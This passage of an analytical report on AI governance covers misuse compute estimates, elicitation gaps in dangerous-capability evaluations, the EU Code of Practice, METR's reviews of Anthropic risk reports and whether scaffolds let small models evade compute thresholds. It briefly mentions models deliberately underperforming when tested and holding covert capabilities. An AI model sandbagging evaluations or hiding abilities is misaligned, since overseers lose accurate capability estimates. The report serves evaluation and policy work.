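| Activity | Operations |
|---|---|
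| Fraudulent email campaign | 10¹⁵ to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Social media campaign | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Transcribing a call centre's calls for a day | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a company's email for a day | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation system | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

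On these figures, only training the recommendation system clearly needs more compute than both campaigns, and the two smallest uses need less. The email-screening estimate looks too low, because Puri counts 800,000 tokens, while a thousand employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens would receive 10 million. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 10¹⁶, still below most of the range for the social media campaign.

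Puri's broader point still holds after the correction. Harmful and ordinary uses overlap so much in the amount of computation they need that no limit on it could separate them. For example, a company that transcribes calls every day for a few years would use as much computation as some of the campaigns.

#### Whether small models are good enough

Having enough computation doesn't guarantee that a campaign will work, and Puri admits that nobody has fully proven that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out the campaigns in the study. He expects that they soon will be able to, if they can't already. The evidence is strongest for single messages. He cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. Another study he cites found that AI-written phishing emails worked as well as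 those written by human experts, but it used Claude 3.5, a closed model of unknown size.

The simulations also leave out much of the work. In the email fraud, Puri assumes the attacker already controls the company accounts that send the messages. A social media campaign needs accounts that the platform doesn't remove and an audience that pays attention, and neither depends much on the model's size.

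Feedback is also slower than in programming. A fraudster learns whether a message worked only when someone responds, and a failed message may lead the target to report it. Long scams are harder for a small model than single messages because it has to keep its story consistent over many exchanges. Puri's estimates cover the cost of generating such a conversation but not the chance that it succeeds.

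## Why dangerous-capability evaluations can report too little

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could carry out a campaign like these, attack a network or help build a weapon. Developers and government institutes give the model tasks that resemble the dangerous ones and measure how often it succeeds. They have to choose a scaffold and a budget, and someone else may later choose better ones. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the evaluation measured and what a capable user could get from the same model. Elicitation is the work evaluators do to shrink that gap, such as improving prompts, adding tools and allowing longer runs.

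### Capability for a given actor

For a safety decision, a model's capability is the best result that a particular actor could get from it, with a stated budget, level of skill and period of time:

capability for an actor = highest success rate among all the methods the actor could find and afford in that period

A model's capability depends on the method used to elicit it, which includes the scaffold, the tools, the number of tokens and any fine-tuning. The same weights can therefore be much more capable when used by a government laboratory with a year to work than by a fraudster with a laptop and a weekend.

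An evaluation tries one method or a few. An actor who can use the same methods can do at least as well, and possibly better, so the result is a lower bound on what that actor could do with the model. A high score can show that the model has a dangerous ability, but evaluators can't rule out that ability just because the methods they tried did not work.

The score can be unreliable even as a lower bound. In a small test, luck can push it above or below the true success rate. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The score can also overstate what an actor could achieve with the model if the evaluation provides help the actor would not have, such as telling the model after each attempt whether it was right.

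### Where the gap comes from

An evaluation that uses a weak scaffold can miss most of what a model can do. Wang and Huang's 4.7-billion-parameter model scored 15.0 instead of 96.8 in its worst scaffold, so an evaluator who tried only that scaffold would have greatly underestimated it.

A small inference budget stops runs before they finish, and a pass-or-fail score counts those runs as failures, just as if the model were unable to do the task. AISI found, across 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person an hour use millions of tokens, and tasks that take a week can use billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

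Evaluators may also test a model without fine-tuning it for the task. A few hours of extra training made one of Santillana's small security models write valid tool calls reliably, at least on examples from its training data. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, and can train away its refusals at the same time. Users can fine-tune a closed model only if the provider offers it.

Finally, people invent new scaffolds after a model's release. The GVS5H results came from an outside company that ran the published weights of Qwen3.8-27B, so Alibaba could not have included them in tests before publication. More work before release can close the other gaps but not this one, because the new scaffolds don't exist yet.

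A model may also deliberately underperform when it detects a test, and a better scaffold or a larger budget will not reliably prevent that.

### How large the measured gaps are

The best-controlled evidence concerns small token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in the same plain scaffold. Each run had a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The scaffold summarized the earlier parts of a conversation when it grew too long. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and a task counted as solved if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct, while in the rest it only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

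The table shows how much higher the average score was with this study's budget than with the largest budget commonly used in published evaluations.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
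| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gaps range from almost nothing to about 12 points, though the FrontierMath figure is imprecise because 11.7 points is only about one and a half problems out of 12. The software gains are small partly because the table starts from a high token limit. Published Terminal-Bench evaluations allow between 930,000 and 7.3 million tokens, and the table starts at the top of that range. When AISI raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%. An evaluator who set a limit near the bottom of the published range would therefore miss much more than the table shows.

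The gap also depends on which limit the evaluators relax. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely changed the score, but the best of several submitted answers scored 14.2 points higher than the first. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with automatic feedback on whether the model's answers were right. A real user would need a reliable way to check answers to get the larger gain.

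A token budget that was large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while those of later models mostly kept rising. Newer models also solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. A small budget can also make progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

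These experiments don't measure everything a dedicated user might do. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and describe the results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. They also tested only large models. For small models, the best evidence of a gap comes from harmless tasks, such as the one on which GVS5H added 25.6 points to Qwen3.8-27B's score.

#### When the tests are too easy

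An evaluation can understate a model's ability when its tasks are too easy. The longest task in AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks would take a person 12 hours. AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens. It later estimated a 14-hour horizon for the leading models with a larger token budget. That is longer than any task in the set as it stood in May, so the estimate is partly an extrapolation.

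METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, ran into the same problem with Claude Mythos 5. It chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but they were not hard enough to provide one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update on public models, that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Better elicitation doesn't help when a model already solves nearly every task, because only harder tasks can show what more it can do.

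### A model that passes at one budget and fails at another

AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches a 20% success rate.

Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes 4.64 doublings. If each doubling adds the same number of points, as it roughly did on AISI's cyber tasks, it is worth 25 ÷ 4.64, or about 5.4 points:

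success rate = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(tokens ÷ 2 million)

AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. If that works out at 20 cents per million tokens, the results are:

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2.00 | $11 |
| 14 million | 20% | $2.80 | $14 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10.00 | $33 |

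A developer who tested with only 2 million tokens would report a score one quarter of the threshold. The same model reaches the threshold at about 14 million tokens, for less than $3 an attempt.

An actor could also spend the money on several short attempts. If the model has a 5% chance on every task and the attempts are independent, five attempts with 2 million tokens each succeed at least once 23% of the time. That exceeds 20% and uses 10 million tokens in total. But if the model always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the rest, more short attempts add nothing. Evaluators need the results for individual tasks to tell these cases apart, and the threshold has to include a limit on the number of attempts.

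The last column of the table shows cost per success, a measure that the security company Irregular proposed. It is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On the hard challenges that AISI and Irregular examined, this cost first fell and then rose as the budget grew, because long runs often continue after a fatal mistake. They suggest that evaluators look for the budget where it is lowest. That is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost someone who can keep trying, but a poor way to decide when to stop testing against a capability threshold. In the example, cost per success is lowest at the smallest budget, but an attacker with only one chance would pay for the largest, where the success rate is six times as high.

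### A sound procedure

A developer can't test every method, but a few habits make a low score much more informative.

1. **Choose the actor.** The evaluators state how much money, skill, equipment and time the actor has, and whether a failed attempt can be repeated. They may need several actors. As McFadyen and colleagues point out, results at large budgets indicate what a well-funded group could do, while results at small ones indicate how accessible the ability is.

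2. **Tune the scaffold on separate tasks.** Evaluators should try several different scaffolds and improve them on practice tasks, then run the final tests on tasks they have not used for tuning. Otherwise the score partly reflects prompts that fit those particular tasks. The actor's own scaffold may be tuned for exactly one target, so it can still do better. AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025.

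3. **Raise the budget until scores level off.** McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast a score is still rising from the last doubling of the budget:

   remaining growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

This is the number of points a tenfold increase would add at the current rate. They describe growth of less than 1 point as weak. The model in the example gains 5.4 points from its last doubling, or 18 points per tenfold increase, so its evaluators should continue.

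4. **Inspect the failures.** A run may fail because a tool crashed, the model refused, the tokens ran out or the model didn't understand the task. More elicitation could fix some of these. Failures can also reveal real limits. METR saw Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. That helped it to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, although the tests had set no upper limit.

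5. **Report the whole curve.** Readers need the score at each budget, along with the scaffold, the number of attempts and any limits on time, steps or spending. Without them, a reader can't distinguish a weak model from a test that stopped too soon.

6. **Add a margin.** Safeguards should start below the level that would be dangerous, to allow for improvements between this test and the next.

7. **Set dates for retesting.** Evaluators should also retest early if someone publishes a much better scaffold, prices fall sharply, or the model gets new tools.

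Deciding whether a score has levelled off is harder than the formula suggests. The FrontierMath test had 12 problems with five attempts at each, or 60 attempts for each type of feedback. A single success in the second half of the budget therefore shows up as growth of 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget. The curve counts as flat only if no attempt succeeds in that half, which can easily happen by chance.

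A flat curve may also reflect limits of the test, such as a cap on the number of steps. Two flat curves can have opposite causes. On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. For a small model, a flat curve in one scaffold is weak evidence that a different scaffold wouldn't help, since scaffolds differ in more than the number of tokens they allow.

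#### How large a margin should be

Suppose another model succeeds 12% of the time at the budget the evaluators chose for the actor, and gains 4 points each time that budget doubles. The threshold is again 20%, and the next test is in six months. If token prices halve by then, the same money will buy twice as many tokens, which adds 4 points. If the developer also allows 6 points for better scaffolds, the expected score is 12 + 4 + 6, or 22%. The developer should apply the safeguards now or retest much sooner, even though the model is well below the threshold today.

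The allowance for scaffolds is the hardest part to justify, because past gains range from nothing to more than 25 points. To set it, developers could look at how much outside scaffolds improved their previous models on similar tasks. They should also use a realistic budget when they estimate the pace of progress, since tests with small budgets can make progress look slower than it is and the next test seem less urgent.

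Retesting offers less protection when the weights are open. The provider of a closed model can add filters or restrict access after a worrying result, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. An open-weight model therefore needs a larger safety margin before release.

### What the EU Code and developers' plans require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, which are broadly risks of large-scale harm. The EU's Code of Practice describes how providers can meet this duty. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act.

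The Code's elicitation rules are fairly demanding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match what potential misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model. Examples include changing inference compute, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. These cover three of the four sources of the gap, but not scaffolds that nobody has invented yet.

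The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out systemic risk. For elicitation, that exception should rarely apply, because a weaker method gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer might still use the exception for a model that fails even the simplest parts of a task in every scaffold. The Code's safety chapter applies to model providers, not AI systems, so the model's provider has to anticipate what other people's scaffolds could do.

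Evaluation continues throughout a model's life under the Code. METR (2025) turned the Code's provisions into a safety framework that specifies what triggers light and full evaluations, both during development and after release. The framework also requires "appropriate safety margins", which leaves the size of the margin to the developer, who has a commercial reason to keep it small.

The Code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, unless a company can't find a qualified evaluator or its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. That leaves a loophole, because two models with equal scores at a small elicitation budget can differ a lot at a larger one. A fair comparison would test both models with the same scaffolds and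 a wide range of budgets.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the pattern that developers' plans have tended to follow. A developer lists ways that future models could cause harm, identifies weaker abilities that would appear before the dangerous ones, and tests for the weaker ones with stand-in tasks. If a model shows these early abilities, the developer stops until it has adequate precautions. This assumes that the gap, in time and compute, between the early abilities and the dangerous ones is large enough for evaluators to react.

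Scaffolds weaken that assumption. A developer can pause its next training run when a model shows an early warning sign, but someone else might use a new scaffold to bring the already released model up to the threshold. The margin therefore has to cover improvements that need no further training.

The Future of Life Institute compares Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud against the Code's elicitation rules. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and results over five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are better than a single short attempt, but a flexible limit is informative only if the developer also reports whether the score was still rising when the runs ended.

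### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

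That reasoning makes elicitation very important, because any elicitation gap directly weakens the case that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough. A model that is safe because its safeguards work may stay safe even if evaluators have somewhat underestimated its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe". The October review did not test this independently. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

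A second review, in November, shows what can happen without a margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR had much more access this time, including to extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

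In the public version of its report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic conceded the true factor might plausibly exceed 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Research speed is so hard to measure that an estimate only 1.5% below the threshold is hardly evidence that the true factor is below it. With even a modest safety margin, Anthropic would have treated the threshold as crossed.

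Capability thresholds can also change. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its previous risk report and the August one. Anyone comparing successive reports has to check whether a model's position changed because of the model or the threshold.

Evidence from outside an evaluation can help, as an earlier review shows. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Much of the evidence came from a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own later tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in a key field.

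Widespread use is a kind of elicitation, since users try many scaffolds that no evaluator would have thought of. When all of them fail to make a model do something useful and profitable, that is some evidence that the model can't do it. This evidence is much weaker for weapons and cybercrime, because people who succeed have good reason to keep quiet. It also comes only after release, which is too late to prevent misuse of open weights.

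### Does strong elicitation exaggerate the risk?

A developer could object that such thorough testing is unrealistic because most criminals will not fine-tune a model, build a custom scaffold and pay for long runs. Some tests also count successes that an attacker couldn't use. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even when the model couldn't have identified which one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. METR similarly warns in its guide to autonomy evaluations that evaluators can overestimate a model if they dismiss real failures as technical faults. Overestimates can lead to unnecessary safeguards, which block legitimate work and delay useful models.

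Much of this is fair, but it mainly supports choosing carefully which attacker an evaluation simulates. If that attacker couldn't check answers, the scaffold shouldn't check them for the model. If the concern is a novice with $20, the relevant score is at the low-spending end of the curve, with an ordinary scaffold. Evaluators should also distinguish a model's ability from the chance that someone will use it to cause harm, which also depends on motives, materials and defences.

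Lack of skill is a weak protection, though, because one skilled person can publish a scaffold that many unskilled people can then run. The memdoor replication of GVS5H suggests that a published scaffold can also work in other people's software. Prices also fall, so a run that only a company can afford this year may be within an individual's budget next year.

Strong elicitation can exaggerate risk, but that doesn't make weak elicitation a good basis for reassurance. A developer who calls a model safe because it scored 5% is making a claim about every method nobody tried. To support that claim, the developer also needs scores that level off in several different scaffolds, failures that extra tokens and tools would not fix, or safeguards strong enough for a more capable model. The developer can relax the safeguards after further tests if the estimate is too high, but may have no way to correct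 the mistake if it is too low and the weights are already public.

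## Whether scaffolding defeats compute thresholds

Thorough elicitation is too expensive to repeat for every new model, so several laws first use training compute to decide which models need it. A scaffold doesn't add to training compute. In principle, a developer could train a modest model, add the missing capabilities with a scaffold and stay below every threshold, even though the finished system could do what lawmakers were worried about.

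### What the rules count

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as currently published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

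A model can come under these duties without reaching 10²⁵. The Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including training compute, number of parameters, benchmark results and number of users. One criterion covers the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". According to the AI Act Service Desk, autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

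The EU AI Act's training compute total covers work that improves a model before deployment. Heim and Koessler quote Recital 111, which gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. A scaffold that generates training data therefore adds to the total, while one that runs after release does not. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so by this test its author never becomes a provider, however much the scaffold improves the model. The Act's separate rules for AI systems may still apply to the finished product.

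The rules are less clear for small models made from large ones. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) interprets the guidelines as adding the original model's compute to the new model's total when a developer distils or quantizes the original. But the guidelines' annex excludes the compute used to train a teacher model whose answers serve as training data.

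California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute with a revenue test to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements, according to Ord (2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect in January 2027, place similar duties on large frontier developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

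The strictest limits are in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the treaty would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOP, and would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Consequence | Treatment of inference |
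|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Not counted after release, but tools and autonomy can support a designation |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶, plus revenue | Transparency requirements | Not counted |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Reports to the government | Not counted |
| MIRI's proposal | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ | Oversight or prohibition | Not counted |

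*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) says that neither the AI Act nor the executive order addresses inference. This is true of their thresholds but overstates the case for the AI Act as a whole. Annex XIII covers tools, and under the EU's Code of Practice, providers of models above the threshold should account for inference compute when they evaluate them.

### A model below the line

Alibaba has not published the amount of text it used to train Qwen3.8-27B. If it used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for the Qwen3 models, then the training compute was

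6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 58% of the EU threshold and about a seventeenth of California's. The model would still count as general-purpose in the EU under the European Commission's criterion of 10²³ FLOP, but it would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. MIRI's treaty would have prohibited training it.

For models whose training compute is known or estimated, the table divides a threshold by that compute. The result is the compute-equivalent gain the model would need to match an unscaffolded model at the threshold. The figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, comes from the conference poster *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, 2026).

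| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain needed to equal 10²⁵ | Gain needed to equal 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10²³ | 27 times | 270 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10²³ | 18 times | 180 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 times | 60 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3 times | 29 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 2 times | 20 times |
| 27-billion-parameter example | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 times | 17 times |

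A scaffold that improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would effectively put four of the six models above the EU threshold and none above California's. The measured gains range from zero to far more than tenfold, depending on the task, so a model may be effectively above a threshold for contest programming and below it for translation.

### The argument against the thresholds

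Ord gives the best-known example of the problem. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The numbers follow from a rule of thumb in Ord's earlier essay for Forethought, which works in orders of magnitude:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

If each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, 10,000 times more inference would make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP equivalent to one trained with roughly 10²⁷. The GVS5H scaffold made Qwen3.8-27B write about 2.5 times as many tokens. By the same rule, that increase would raise a model trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the equivalent of about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just past the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The rule ignores differences between tasks and scaffolds, so this only shows how little extra inference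 a model close to the threshold needs to cross it.

Ord's position softened over 2025. In the February essay, Ord warns that inference scaling could break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. In the October report, Ord writes only that it complicates them, which is not necessarily a reason to abandon them. Large models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train.

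*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is more critical and calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Search tools and longer prompts can supply up-to-date biological or security knowledge with little or no extra training compute. Products also often chain several models together, and the rules Hooker examined do not specify whether to add up their compute. None of those rules justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number.

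Much of Hooker's evidence, however, is about better training. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. This is a good reason to doubt that size determines ability, but the comparison didn't involve a scaffold.

Caparelli Piochi's main example has a similar weakness. DeepSeek-R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 with training compute well below the EU line. Its developer had trained it to reason at length, so the result combines training with inference. The poster also gives no training compute for o1, so the match does not show that R1 reached the level of a model above the line. A second example, which is hypothetical, is closer to scaffolding. A cybersecurity agent's underlying model looks safe in a single call, but with tools the agent can search for weaknesses, test attacks and read about newly disclosed flaws.

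Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a powerful model while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use an unusually large amount of inference compute, which is the only one of the four that needs no further training.

The argument that scaffolds defeat a threshold has four premises:

1. Scaffolds raise small models to a level the threshold was meant to catch.
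2. The improvement extends to dangerous tasks.
3. The people who would misuse the models can afford to run the scaffolds.
4. The rule has no way to reach a model except through its training compute.

If all four are true, a dangerous system can escape the rule. They are not equally well supported.

### The level a threshold is meant to catch

A compute threshold might be meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023, and Heim and Koessler report estimates that put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it. If that level is the ability of those two models, the threshold misses many models that were trained with less compute but have probably matched them on some tasks.

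Fixed compute thresholds would track capability less well over time even without scaffolds, which are probably not the main reason for the decline. By the lowest estimates, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years of progress would cut the compute needed from 10²⁵ to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. This 27-fold reduction is larger than the tenfold gain often used for scaffolds and reasoning, though it is uncertain because small models may have benefited less from this progress than large ones.

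The other possible aim is to catch the most advanced models at any given time. The AI Act fits this aim better, because it defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission wrote in a 2024 question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, that it might update the threshold so that it continues to single out these models.

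By that standard, a small model has to keep up with a leading model that also has a good scaffold, and the first premise is weak. Qwen3.8-27B with GVS5H matched a single call to Fable 5 on contest problems but trailed it on the Ruby on Rails tasks, where both used the same scaffold. Heim and Koessler predicted roughly this in 2024. They thought that improvements after training would make models more capable but would rarely let one skip several generations, partly because some techniques work better on larger models.

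Ruiloba Portilla argues, in a related reply to Ord, that extra inference is unlikely to raise a model's effective compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Scores level off as models write more tokens, so the amount of training seems to limit how much extra inference can add. This argument does not cover repeated sampling with a verifier, because the data do not include it.

Ord acknowledges the plateaus but expects developers to overcome them, and points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that a weak model can use a huge amount of inference, only that a strong one can.

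For public safety, the fixed level matters more. The first premise is therefore partly true on tasks with good verifiers, which is where it matters most. It is mostly false as a criticism of the EU's aims.

### Whether the gain covers dangerous tasks

The best evidence for the second premise comes from the search for software flaws. gpt-oss-20b usually found the FreeBSD flaw when run inside Fort's nano-analyzer, although its training compute was about one eighteenth of the EU threshold. The evidence on exploits and long network attacks comes from much larger models.

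For biological weapons, a scaffold cannot do the user's laboratory testing. A compute threshold may still miss a small model that gives dangerous advice, but that danger comes from the model's own knowledge rather than the scaffold.

Small models can already write convincing fraudulent messages and propaganda without a scaffold. Compute thresholds near 10²⁵ FLOP never covered those models, so scaffolding does not defeat the thresholds for these uses. A lawmaker who wants to prevent fraud needs another kind of rule.

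### Who can afford the scaffold

The third premise is the easiest to accept, because even a heavy scaffold is cheap for someone with only a few tasks.

Ord applies this point to stolen and published weights. If a model needs a lot of inference compute to perform well, its weights are less valuable to anyone who wants to run it for many users. But someone who needs good answers to only a few questions, such as how to get access to chemical or biological weapons, can pay for that compute, and more models become good enough for that purpose.

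This undermines one advantage of counting training compute, which is that it tracks cost. Someone who downloads open weights spends nothing on training, and a lack of compute rarely stops them. Laboratory equipment or access to a network is usually harder to get.

### Whether compute is the only route

The fourth premise is false for the EU. The Commission could designate a model trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it found that the model's capabilities were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII requires it to consider the tools the model has access to, which gives it a reason to test the model inside a scaffold. It is less certain how far the Commission could rely on a scaffold that an unrelated company wrote after the model's release, because the annex mentions the model's tools and autonomy but not scaffolds.

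The premise fits California much better. According to Ord, regulators could switch to a capability-based threshold under the AI Act but not under SB 53. A small model whose scaffold makes it dangerous would therefore stay outside the California law until the legislature changed it. However, a scaffold would have a harder time closing the gap there, because the example model would need a 17-fold gain to match an unscaffolded model at 10²⁶ FLOP. The revoked executive order let the Secretary of Commerce change the technical conditions for reporting, so its two numerical thresholds were not fixed.

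The EU's power to designate models is useful only if the Commission learns about the problem in time. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before those powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

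If a company publishes a scaffold that makes a small open-weight model good at attacking networks, the Commission has to hear about it, test the combination and reach a decision before any duties apply. Those duties then fall on the model's developer, who may have had nothing to do with the scaffold and cannot recall the weights. By then, imposing them may achieve little.

### When the gain goes back into training

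A scaffold can also help a developer produce a better model. Ord describes a loop in which the developer uses extra inference to improve a model's answers, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra inference, and repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. A search program ran the network thousands of times to choose stronger moves, and the network then learned to predict those moves.

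After training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of about 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone played at a professional level, but it had not learned everything the search added. Gai and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate their scaffold, and it also performed worse than the scaffold. Ord notes that no laboratory has yet publicly succeeded with the full loop for language models.

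Compute thresholds handle this route better than they handle ordinary scaffolding, because the EU counts the compute used to generate training data. But Ord argues that the Act requires oversight only once a model reaches the EU market, so a company could improve a model in private for months. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Pistillo, who finds that the Act also covers internal use, with narrow exceptions.

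MIRI's separate limit on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, would apply much earlier. Reinforcement learning takes about ten operations per parameter for each practice token, so a 27-billion-parameter model would reach the limit after about 370 billion tokens, if the treaty counts generating the practice answers as well as training on them. Ruiloba Portilla considers this threat harder to dismiss than scaffolding after release. The evidence for it is circumstantial, mainly that inference is getting cheaper and developers are training smaller models on more text.

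### Where a tenfold gain would put the line

If scaffolds make every model perform as if it had ten times the training compute, then a regulator who wants to catch the same level of ability has to divide the threshold by ten:

new threshold = old threshold ÷ compute-equivalent gain

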